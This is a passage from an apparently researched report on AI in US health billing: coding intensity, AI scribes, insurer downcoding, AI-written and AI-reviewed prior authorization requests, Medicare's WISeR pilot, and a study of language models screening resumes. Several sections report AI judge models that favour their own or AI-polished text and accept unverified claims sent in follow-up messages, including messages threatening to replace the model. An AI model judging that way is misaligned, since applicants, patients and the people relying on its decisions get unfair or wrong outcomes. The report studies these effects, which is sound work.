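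The team estimated that coding intensity accounted for about 20% of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024, or roughly 1.8 percentage points. It also estimated that the anemia diagnosis alone cost $22 million. Wennberg and colleagues report this as the total for their study period, while the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports it for a single year.

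### How the association reached its national figures

The much larger numbers that made headlines come from a Blue Cross Blue Shield Association press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*, not from the Wennberg analysis. According to the release, aggressive coding with AI may be linked to about $663 million of spending on hospital stays nationwide and at least $1.67 billion on outpatient care.

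Only the association's article on the study outlines a method. Analysts began with hospitals that had announced their use of AI, or whose vendors had. At one of these, a measure of case complexity rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in the same state. The analysts then searched all facilities nationwide for those whose billing followed the same pattern as the known adopters'. The dollar figures are based on these matches, but the association doesn't publish the matching rule, the number of hospitals matched or the calculation.

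This procedure largely assumes the AI effect it is meant to measure. The total could include a hospital that had never bought a coding tool, simply because its codes rose quickly, and the estimate would count that rise as an effect of AI. The outpatient figure has even less support because the detailed analysis covers only inpatient claims. Both figures are best read as rough guesses at how much fast-rising coding might cost, with AI's share unknown.

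### Whether the pattern points to AI

In the March analysis, the case that AI contributed to the rise rests on timing, public announcements and surveys. DHInsights, a digital health publication, points out that the research doesn't establish which AI tools the hospitals used, if any. The timing evidence is also weaker than it looks. Wennberg and colleagues place significant deployment by early adopters in 2024 and 2025, but more than half of the eventual rise in the complex share at the top 10% of hospitals had happened by the last quarter of 2023, when the share was 54.2%. They also cite studies that found a similar upward drift between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding by hand.

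The absence of a transfusion can't show that a particular diagnosis of postpartum anemia was wrong, because transfusion was never the usual treatment. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association, a body for hospital finance staff, says in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors manage many cases with iron, medication or observation. The association's own figures support him. In early 2022, before the surge, at most one in five women with the diagnosis had a transfusion at the fast-growth hospitals (0.8 ÷ 4.0), and at most one in seven did at the other hospitals.

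Stack argues that AI tools find conditions that were always in the record but that hospitals used to miss. The 2022 figures fit this account, because the fast-growth hospitals coded anemia about half as often as the others that year. But some of that gap comes from how the team chose the groups, since hospitals selected for a sharp rise tend to be ones that happened to start low. Undercoding also explains the rise from 4% to about 8% better than the further rise to 12.3%, which is well above the rate at the other hospitals. For undercoding to explain the whole rise, the other hospitals would still have to be missing about a third of their cases.

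The chart audit is the best evidence of inflation, since the reviewer looked at patients' records instead of inferring illness from treatment. If its result holds for all the coded cases, fewer than 4.7% of that system's maternity admissions had a valid anemia code (20% of 23.5%). Fuller recording could then explain only a small part of the increase. But the audit covered one hospital system, which the insurer picked because it was extreme, and the insurer stood to save money if the codes were found invalid. Wennberg and colleagues don't report how many charts the insurer reviewed or which criteria it applied. The audit makes inflation at that system likely, whether people or software assigned the codes.

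### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) first responded in Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026), before it had reviewed the analysis. It said that simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who remain in hospital are sicker on average. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published in August, also cites an aging population, more chronic disease and changes in the coding rules. It argues that AI makes coding more accurate within those rules, and that hospitals are legally required to code properly.

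An older population and a shift to outpatient care could plausibly produce a few points of growth over three years at most hospitals, but they don't explain why one maternity diagnosis tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

The AHA fact sheet's main figure is a 5% rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024, which it cites as evidence that patients are sicker. But the index is an average of DRG payment weights, so it rises whenever hospitals code more complications, whether or not patients are sicker. To show a change in patients' health, the AHA would need data that doesn't come from billing codes, such as vital signs or lab results on admission.

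It also accuses insurers of hypocrisy. Medicare's payment advisers reported in 2025 that upcoding, which means using codes more severe than the case warrants, contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. Some of the insurers that complain about hospitals' codes have told investors that their own members are sicker. That is a good reason to want independent data, but it has no bearing on whether the anemia codes were right.

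### Health systems known to use scribes

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* avoids one of the March analysis's weaknesses by starting from known users of AI, six large health systems that had announced their use of ambient scribes. Trilliant, a data and research company, compared the share of office visits that these systems billed at the two highest levels in 2018 and 2024. Depending on the system, the share rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 13 to 20 points for new patients. At one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%.

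The study has no comparison group, and most of its period predates the rapid spread of scribes. The billing rules also changed midway through. Since 2021, doctors have been able to bill for a high-level visit based on complex decisions or a long visit, without documenting an extensive physical exam. An earlier Trilliant analysis found a shift in the same direction at doctors' offices nationwide, where level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. The six systems might have seen much of their increase even without scribes.

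Trilliant thinks fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. That argument applies only to deliberate fraud. If many clinics buy the same product and it tends to suggest the higher of two defensible codes, their billing will rise together without anyone conspiring. Trilliant more persuasively suggests that doctors may have undercoded for years because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for overbilling.

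*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used records of 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, from January 2023 to April 2025. During that time, 698 of the doctors began using a scribe, each choosing when to start. The study compared the change in each adopter's billing with the change over the same weeks among doctors without a scribe, and adjusted for factors such as the patients' other illnesses.

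Doctors who adopted the documentation software billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits a week. Holmgren and colleagues value the additional RVUs at $3,044 per doctor per year, far below the $13,000 in the vendor's advertisement. Insurers denied the same proportion of claims in both groups.

The increase per visit was only 0.04 RVUs, or about $1.30 at the same Medicare rate. A doctor with 20 visits a week would gain 0.8 RVUs, less than half of the total weekly increase, so much of the extra income probably came from seeing more patients. This is the best evidence on how scribes affect office billing, and it suggests a small effect on coding intensity. However, it comes from one academic center, and doctors who volunteered early may differ from the rest. The study also covers only scribes in outpatient care, not the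 software that searches hospital charts for secondary diagnoses, which is where the Blue Cross plans say most of their extra costs arise.

### The September 2026 analysis

The association published a broader analysis of hospital stays in September 2026. *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that hospitals billed 40% of inpatient stays as medically complex in late 2025, up from 37% in early 2023. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more intense coding, measured against 2023, cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over two years, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses. The $942 million covers the association's own insurers over a different period from the $663 million national estimate, so it does not confirm that estimate and should not be added to it.

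This time the analysts used the example of major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, coded diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55%, and those of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Recorded anemia again rose without an increase in transfusions. Luke Chalker, a co-author, said the gap between diagnosis and treatment "suggests that AI is identifying more billable conditions, not sicker patients." Patients may have been no sicker, but the gap alone can't show whether AI, a human coder or a new hospital policy added the codes.

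The association gave a plausible reason to suspect software. The secondary diagnoses behind most of the cost "may be derived from single laboratory values," according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add...* (2026). A program can check every lab result for every patient, which human coders don't have time to do. The AHA replied that the analysis lacked the context needed to judge the tools' effects. Companies that sell the tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation, as LaPointe reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026).

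### Telling a fuller record from an inflated one

A hypothetical patient's hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, drops somewhat after she gives birth. If her doctor repeats the test the next morning and prescribes iron, anemia belongs on the claim, and software that catches a forgotten code makes the record more accurate. If nobody acts on the result and she goes home as planned, the lab value is real, but the diagnosis probably doesn't meet the official requirement that it affect her care. If her hemoglobin was still normal, the anemia code is false. An insurer that sees only the claim can't tell these cases apart.

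Her chart would settle the matter in most cases. A convincing study would draw random charts from before and after a hospital switched on its coding software, and have clinicians judge each diagnosis without knowing which period it came from. If the software were mostly recovering missed conditions, the number of codes would rise while the proportion that passed review stayed about the same. If the software were inflating the codes, that proportion would fall. Comparing hospitals with known start dates, as Holmgren and colleagues did with doctors, would help show whether the software was responsible. None of the studies described here combines blinded chart review with this kind of comparison.

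For office visits, Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the audio with the signed note to detect what they call "chart-stuffing." Trilliant Health likewise argues that scribes create a record that insurers could check. But GAO notes that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. An audio audit would also miss cases where clinicians change what they say to shape the note. In the English pilot described earlier, clinicians changed how they spoke so that the software would pick up their reasoning. A doctor could also mention an old, stable illness aloud because it supports a higher billing level, and the note would still match the recording.

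Even a truthful increase in codes can make payments wrong. The higher tier's price reflects the care that patients with complications are expected to need. When software starts to find milder cases, the average patient in that tier needs less care. At the fast-growth hospitals, transfusions went from at most 20% of coded anemia cases to at most 10%, as one would expect whether the added cases were mild or false. Recovering the money is the natural remedy for false codes, but real, mild cases give the insurer no false claim to dispute. The sensible response to those is to lower the tier's price or define the complication more strictly.

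### Automatic downcoding

Insurers have mostly chosen a quicker method called downcoding, in which they pay for a visit at a lower level than the doctor billed. Becker's reports that large insurers had complained to investors about aggressive coding since mid-2025. One response was a Cigna policy called R49, with a start date of October 1, 2025. Under the policy, Cigna may pay for level 4 and 5 visits, including consultations, at one level lower when the "encounter criteria on the claim" don't support the billed level. The American Medical Association quoted that wording in a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy on the grounds that it conflicted with the coding guidelines (AMA, 2025).

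Cigna's downcoding policy targets doctors who regularly bill at high levels for what look like routine problems. The primary diagnosis is among the criteria, according to Cantrell (2025) in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*. Cigna expects the policy to affect about 3% of the providers in its network, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*. Doctors can submit their clinical documentation for reconsideration and then appeal.

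Accounts conflict on whether the policy is in effect. According to a note in Cantrell's article, Cigna paused it in California after the state's medical association asked regulators whether it was legal. *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy*, from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM), reports a pause without limiting it to California. But the radiologists describe the policy as implemented, and DecisionHealth's *E/M* (2026), a February newsletter for medical coders, states that it took effect on October 1. ASP RCM Solutions, a billing company that sells help with appeals, also treats it as active. Cigna is most likely applying R49 outside California, although none of these sources is a current statement from Cigna. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, reports that more insurers are adopting similar automatic policies.

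The AHA objects that such programs reduce payment without anyone reading the medical record. If so, the quality of a scribe's note doesn't affect the initial decision, because the insurer's software checks only the claim. A doctor with an honest, detailed note gets the same reduction as one with a padded note unless they contest it. Trilliant gives $10 to $40 as an illustrative difference in payment between levels. If an appeal takes half an hour of staff time, a practice may accept the lower payment even when its original claim was correct.

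An insurer that looks for doctors who bill more than their peers can miss an increase across a whole specialty. If every practice in the specialty adopts the same AI scribe and the average billing level rises, a doctor who would have stood out in 2025 no longer does. The insurer would then have to lower its payment rates for everyone or stop comparing doctors with one another.

### Why early gains may not last

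Dai and colleagues expect the price cuts, and they call the process a coding arms race. Clinics that adopt scribes early earn more from more detailed documentation. As more clinics follow, insurers respond with audits, downcoding and lower base rates at the next contract negotiation. In Medicare Advantage, the government can reduce its payments to offset the higher risk scores, as it already does to some extent. Clinics that adopt late miss the early income and still get the lower rates.

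In an invented example, ten clinics each bill an insurer $1 million a year. Nine adopt AI scribes and bill 10% more for the same care, which raises the total to $10.9 million. The insurer then cuts all its rates by about 8.3% to bring the total back to $10 million. Each of the nine now earns about $1,009,000, a gain of less than 1%, and still has to pay for the software. The tenth clinic earns about $917,000, so it has a strong reason to buy a scribe even if its doctors were happy with their notes. If it does, the total rises again, and another cut would return all ten clinics to $1 million each, before the cost of the software.

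The argument is based on economic reasoning, not measurement, and it holds only if insurers can impose the cuts. A hospital system that dominates its region can refuse a lower rate. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in denials among scribe users, but their data end six months before Cigna's policy began. A claim paid one level lower also may not count as denied.

So far, insurers seem to expect to pass on at least part of the cost. Actuaries at 27 US health plans ranked AI-enabled "revenue optimization" by hospitals and doctors first among the forces that will push up medical costs in 2027 (AJMC, 2026). Employers and workers would pay for the increase through higher premiums. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare, also expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term, though he predicts savings later (Hughes, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, 2026).

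Dai and colleagues worry most about small practices and clinics that serve poor patients, which may lack the money or staff to adopt these tools early. They want regulators to make insurers' downcoding criteria public and open to appeal, and audits to focus on unjustified codes without penalizing complete notes. They also advise health systems to include terms in their contracts that require scribe vendors to pay refunds if insurers take back the extra revenue.

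## AI-written requests for treatment approval and AI review of them

Under prior authorization, an insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment it did not approve in advance. A mistake at this stage can delay or prevent care, whereas disputes over billing codes begin after the patient has been treated. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) cites estimates that prior authorization cuts medical and drug spending by as much as 5%.

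Insurers can't look up a patient's chart themselves. They decide from summaries that clinics and hospitals send them, and the people who write these are often not clinicians, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

### One request from submission to appeal

Suppose a doctor wants an MRI scan for a patient with two months of back pain. The clinic's staff check whether the patient's plan requires approval and, if so, prepare a request. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on simulated health care paperwork, describes the usual next steps. A nurse at the insurer compares the request with clinical criteria and approves it, asks for more information or passes it to a physician. The physician can call the requesting doctor before deciding, in what insurers call a peer-to-peer. If the insurer denies the scan, the clinic can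 appeal to an independent reviewer and then to an outside review organization.

Vendors sell AI tools for most of these steps. PHTI and *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) both describe several of them.

| Stage | What AI may read | What AI may write |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The patient's chart and the insurer's policy | The form and the argument that the scan is medically necessary |
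| Triage | The request | A rating of how complex the case is |
| Clinical review | The request and its attachments | A summary and a recommendation for the human reviewer |
| Denial | The file and the coverage criteria | The letter explaining the decision |
| Appeal | The denial letter and the chart | A forecast of the appeal's chances and the appeal itself |

If a clinic and an insurer used all of these tools, the insurer's physician could be reading an AI summary of an AI-written request based on an AI-drafted note.

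*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) evaluated letters that three models wrote to request treatment approval in a set of scenarios. All three models' letters had accurate diagnoses, well-organized arguments for medical necessity and thorough accounts of the treatments already tried. But they often lacked billing codes, the period for which the clinic wanted approval, or an adequate follow-up plan. Any of these problems can cause a request to fail, even when the insurer agrees that the patient needs the treatment. The study assessed only the letters, so it doesn't show whether an insurer would have approved the requests.

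PHTI reports that insurers initially deny about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, doctors and patients appeal only 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of 1,000 denials, that makes 120 appeals and about 98 reversals, and leaves 880 denials unchallenged. The share of mistakes among those 880 could be lower than 82%, because people probably appeal their strongest cases, and an appeal may include documents that the first reviewer never saw.

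AI models make appeals easier to write, and other software can predict which denials an insurer is likely to reverse. As more people appeal, the success rate will probably fall because the additional cases will be weaker. Patients have also started using AI to write their own appeals. In PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, the law professor Jennifer Oliva predicts that insurers will respond by using more AI themselves.

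### Cheaper exchanges, and more of them

Each cycle of submission and review costs the insurer an estimated $40–50 and the clinic or hospital $20–30, according to PHTI. Automation should make each cycle cheaper, but it may also increase the number of cycles. In a hypothetical example, a request takes one cycle at a combined cost of $70. Automation halves the cost per cycle to $35, but the average request now takes 2.5 cycles, so the total rises to $87.50. At two cycles, the total would be the same as before automation. If requests were more complete and therefore averaged only 1.2 cycles, the total would fall to $42.

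A lower cost per cycle can lead to more cycles. Suppose an insurer could ask for one more document before approving a $600 scan, and 5% of clinics would give up instead of replying. Asking saves the insurer $30 on average, so it is worthwhile if a cycle costs $22.50 but not if it costs $45. The clinic can make a similar calculation about resubmitting. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) describes an arms race in which both sides profit from escalating while the system's total costs rise.

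PHTI's evidence that exchanges are multiplying comes from participants' comments at a closed workshop rather than from measurement. PHTI held the workshop in January 2026 with leaders from health systems, insurers, technology developers, investment firms and federal agencies, and published its account in April. Several participants reported "bot wars," in which automated systems send each other a growing number of messages about a single request. One health care provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

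The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This encourages candor but keeps readers from judging a speaker's interests. PHTI gives no count of messages per request before and after automation, so the reports justify measuring the problem but can't show how common it is. PHTI also found no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim after organizations have paid for the software.

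### What researchers know about insurers' tools

Mello and colleagues published a study of this market in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They describe a review of what vendors offer online, combined with other research and their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care. The study helps explain what the tools do and how they could go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they get a decision right. *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (Brink, 2026) says the study "evaluated" 21 AI tools, which suggests a performance test. Brink works for a company that sells such software to insurers.

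A 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners covered 93 large insurers in 16 states. Of these, 84% used AI for some purpose and 37% used it for prior authorization. Fewer than a quarter told doctors and hospitals when they had used it.

Denial rates have been rising, but the cause is unclear. No study had compared denials, or denials that insurers later reversed, with and without AI, according to an article quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*.

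Mello and colleagues also warn about tools trained on insurers' past decisions. Suppose an insurer has rejected nearly all appeals for a certain back operation. A clinic's software, trained on those rejections, recommends against appealing. The insurer then receives few appeals and has little reason to reconsider, and the software's next version is trained on the same history. The software's predictions can stay accurate even if the denials are wrong.

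### Whether wording changes the decision

A direct experiment would give a judge model the same patient facts twice, once in a clinician's words and once in a writer model's, and count how often the decision changed. None of the studies described here does this for prior authorization, but three from late 2026 come close.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) examines triage, where a model recommends what care a patient needs. The researchers rewrote cases in different styles and kept only those where most clinicians gave the same answer for both versions, so that a change in the model's answer would come from the wording, not the medical facts. When they made the text sound uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a patient should come in for a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6%. A judge model with the same weakness might treat a doctor's honest but hesitant note differently from a polished version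 of it. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a triage recommendation isn't a coverage decision.

*The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tests a task closer to an insurer's work. Its researchers gave judge models requests involving retail and insurance claims, university administration and banking, with written rules and instructions to rely only on verified facts. They also sent supporting notes that added an unverified fact, argued from the facts already on file, appealed to emotion, or contained insults and threats to have the model replaced. Across more than 60,000 model calls, the experiments showed that the models can favor unverified claims that arrive in a separate message.

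An appeal is also a separate message. If it adds that the patient has finished a course of physical therapy, a judge model might accept the claim without the therapist's records. The study didn't cover prior authorization, so how often this happens there is unknown.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added synthetic AI-written content to older hospital records and had models summarize them. Tentative diagnoses that the records didn't support passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. Insurers' reviewers read summaries like these, and a physician who read nothing else could approve a scan for a condition the patient had never shown signs of.

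### Systems that check the criteria during the visit

Some newer products connect the two sides to avoid the back-and-forth. Highmark Health, which owns both an insurer and hospitals, is developing one with Abridge, a maker of ambient scribes. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, has one called Optum Real. According to PHTI, these systems are meant to combine the clinical note, the insurer's policy and the approval decision in one process during the visit, so that an answer takes minutes instead of days. If a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy but the guideline supports 12, the software could offer immediate approval for 12 and explain what the doctor would need to justify the rest.

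The most encouraging figures come from a pilot at Cleveland Clinic of another Optum product, PreCheck Prior Authorization. Optum reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. Software can easily spot an empty field, so a large reduction is plausible. But these are the company's own results, and they don't show whether the requests were accurate or whether the patients needed what they received.

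A prompt that helps a doctor record a missing fact can also distort the record. Suppose an insurer covers an MRI only after six weeks of physical therapy, and the software shows the doctor this rule during the visit. One patient, when asked, says she has gone every week for two months, and this true and relevant fact is added to her note. Another says he went a few times and did some stretches at home, but his note reads "completed six weeks of conservative therapy." The insurer's judge model receives two nearly identical requests and, as written, both meet the rule.

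In the opening section's example, a clinic learned from a denial that it should mention physical therapy. A real-time system gives the doctor the same information before the first note is finished. This makes the note weaker evidence that the patient meets the criterion, because the criterion influenced what went into it. An auditor could still tell the two patients apart with a recording of the visit and a log of what the software displayed.

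Insurers require approval for different services, which complicates these systems. Becker's Payer Issues' *Major insurers share prior authorization requirements for just 14% of services* describes a study of 4,645 billing codes for which Aetna, Humana or UnitedHealthcare required approval. All three required it for only 638. Two patients with the same symptoms could therefore end up with different notes if they have different insurers.

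A federal rule requires Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and children's public insurance plans, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace, to offer a standard electronic connection for prior authorization by January 1, 2027. A clinic's software can use it to check whether a treatment needs approval, retrieve the documentation template and receive the decision. The rule also requires decisions within 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others. Separately, more than 50 health plans have promised that by 2027 they will answer in real time at least 80% of electronic requests that include complete documentation.

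The rule standardizes how insurers communicate but not their medical criteria, which still vary as much as before. Some workshop participants wanted insurers to publish those criteria in a form that software can read. That would spare clinics a lot of guesswork, and it would also reveal exactly what every AI model writing these requests needs to include.

### Medicare's WISeR test

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests. The government encourages them to use AI, but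 a human clinician must review every denial.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. They lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal, but this safeguard depends on patients appealing. If patients appealed as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its share for at least 88 of every 100 denials, whether or not the denials were right. The government also cuts payments for poor quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

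The launch went badly. In February, the government told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three days. EFF's records show that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. The Ohio contractor had told the government that it would approve every request until its software was ready. These records document delays and reports of patients in pain, but they can't show how many patients lost care they needed.

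PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractor in Texas approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. So of every 38 requests not approved at first, about 22 were approved later. The AI may be holding up too many sound requests, or clinics may be supplying missing documents before the physician review. AASM notes that lawyers for EFF compare these figures with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. But WISeR covers only services that the government already suspects are overused, so its approval rate should be lower.

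The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which appears in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services than expected from trends elsewhere.

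Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that use of services the government had planned to include in the approval requirement but then left out did not change significantly. The requirement therefore probably caused the decline in use of the services it covered. The data also include patients outside Medicare, whom the requirement didn't affect, so the decline among Medicare patients may have been larger.

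The study can't show what AI contributed, because it compares prior authorization with no prior authorization. Human reviewers working alone might have had the same effect. Neprash says it is also too early to tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The difference between the pilot states and the others shrank in the second three months. Barnett suggests doctors may be adapting quickly. They may have learned to write requests that pass, but the companies may also have cleared their backlogs, or patients may have received injections they had postponed.

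WISeR was still running in November 2026, but its future is uncertain. In July, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A House spending bill that would have defunded it stalled. The temporary spending law that left the program in place expires on December 11. Democrats, who backed the attempt to end it, take control of both chambers on January 3.

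### Laws that require a human decision

Reports of AI-assisted blanket denials, particularly in Medicare Advantage, have led to class-action lawsuits and congressional investigations (Raza, Gerke and Silcox, *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Four states passed bills in 2025 to stop insurers from using AI to deny care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it. Maryland requires any AI tool to account for the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and lets the state audit the tool. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the Trump administration should let states set such limits.

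How much a human review requirement protects patients depends on how thorough the review is. Suppose the patient's records mention new weakness in one leg, which makes the MRI more urgent, but the AI summary leaves it out. A physician who reads only the summary may sign the denial in good faith. Mello and colleagues therefore want insurers to attest that, in complex cases, a medical professional decides without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to deny. They acknowledge that this would save less time. Insurers haven't published how long their reviewers spend on the files they deny, which would help show whether the reviews are more than a formality.

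Rules that require human review of denials still allow automatic approvals, and Mello and colleagues consider approving clearly allowable requests a good use of AI. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of requests from 2019 to 2023, so automation could spare many patients a delay. But a request that a writer model has fitted closely to the criteria is among the least likely to reach a human reviewer. Insurers could estimate how many of these requests are accurate by checking a random sample of automatic approvals against the patients' charts and any recordings of their visits.

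## Resumes rewritten by the same model that screens them

Unlike the prior authorization studies, research on resumes has tested the effect of wording directly. Xu and colleagues showed judge models two descriptions of the same job seeker, one in the person's own words and one in a model's. The larger models strongly preferred the versions they had written themselves. Later work suggests that much of this apparent self-preference may have been a preference for AI-polished writing from any model. An applicant who writes without AI is at a disadvantage in either case, but the explanation affects the choice of remedy and whether applicants gain anything by guessing which model an employer uses.

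### Two descriptions of one job seeker

The resumes came from LiveCareer, a resume-building site. Real job seekers in 24 occupations had written them before language models were widely used, and 2,245 were usable. Xu and colleagues changed only the summary at the top, where applicants describe themselves in a median of 50 words. They deleted it, gave the rest of the resume to a writer model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words, a limit meant to keep judges from simply rewarding longer text. Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's LLaMA 3.3, each wrote a summary for every resume.

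Each model then received two summaries of the same person in random order, one written by a human and one by the model itself, and had to answer "A" or "B" when asked which candidate was stronger. It did not receive a job advertisement or the rest of the resume.

The two summaries describe the same person but don't contain the same information. In one published example, the applicant wrote about wanting to work in customer service and being friendly and analytical. GPT-4-turbo's version mentions a degree, top customer satisfaction ratings and fluency in Twi, all taken from further down the resume. A recruiter who saw only the summaries might well prefer GPT-4-turbo's. The team therefore ran the experiment again, telling the models to polish the human summary without adding or removing any claims.

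### What the 67% to 82% is a percentage of

Xu and colleagues define a judge model's bias as a difference between two probabilities:

bias = P(chosen | the judge model wrote it) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it)

Every pair contains one summary of each kind. If the judge picks its own summary in a share p of the pairs, the bias is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The bias is 0 for a judge that picks at random and 100% for one that always picks its own summary. Eight of the nine models had raw biases between 26% and 98%, so they picked their own summaries in 63% to 99% of pairs.

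Raw bias includes any real advantage in how well the model writes. To remove this, the team fitted a regression that controls for length, tone, grammar, use of pronouns and overlap with the rest of the resume. What remains is a coefficient β for authorship, which converts back into a bias:

bias = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305, which gives a gap of 0.909 − 0.091, or 82 percentage points. The paper's February 2026 version reports a range of 67% to 82% for the six models with the strongest bias after this adjustment (earlier versions gave other ranges). These figures are also gaps in percentage points, not the share of pairs in which a model picked its own summary, which was about 83% to 91%.

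| Judge model | Adjusted bias, new summary | Equivalent share of own summaries picked | Adjusted bias, polished summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% | 89% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 83% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 64% | 26% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 12% | 56% | 3% |
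| LLaMA 3.2 1B | −1% | 49% | −6% |

The last column is probably the better guide for applicants who write their own summary and ask a model to improve it. Its figures come from the paper's coefficients, converted with the same formula. The bias in this column is smaller, especially for GPT-4o, but still large.

The controls measure features such as length and tone, which only roughly indicate quality. As a second check, the team recruited 18 people online and assigned three to each type of comparison, each rating 30 pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even where the raters preferred the human-written one. This is the paper's best evidence that writing quality doesn't fully explain the models' preference for their own summaries. But it comes from at most 90 pairs per model, and only the pairs in which the raters preferred the human-written summary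 count toward it.

### The simulated shortlists

To estimate how this could affect a job search, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in all 24 occupations, with 30 rounds each. Each round included both versions of five people's summaries, making ten entries for four interview places. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 each served as the judge. A judge with no preference would pick two human-written and two AI-written summaries on average.

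Applicants who used the judge's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture and automotive work. The paper doesn't explain how these percentages were calculated, and elsewhere it uses "more likely" for a gap in percentage points. The AI summaries took about 2.5 of the four places if 60% is a relative increase, or 3.2 if it is the percentage-point gap between the two groups' shares of the places.

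Applicants in a real pool have different qualifications. The simulation deliberately removes those differences, so the judge has little besides wording to compare. It also assumes that exactly half of the entries come from the judge's model. The advantage would disappear if every applicant used that model, though the summaries might then all sound alike. Xu and colleagues worry that the favored style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, but they don't test this.

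### When both applicants use AI

The pattern is much less regular when a judge compares its own summary with another model's. Negative figures below mean the judge preferred the other model's text.

| Judge | Other writer | Raw bias | Adjusted bias | Adjusted bias, polished summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28% | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LLaMA 3.3 | 69% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | −18% | −21% |
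| GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3 | 45% | 5% | −25% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7% | 2% | 6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | GPT-4o | 2% | −3% | 33% |

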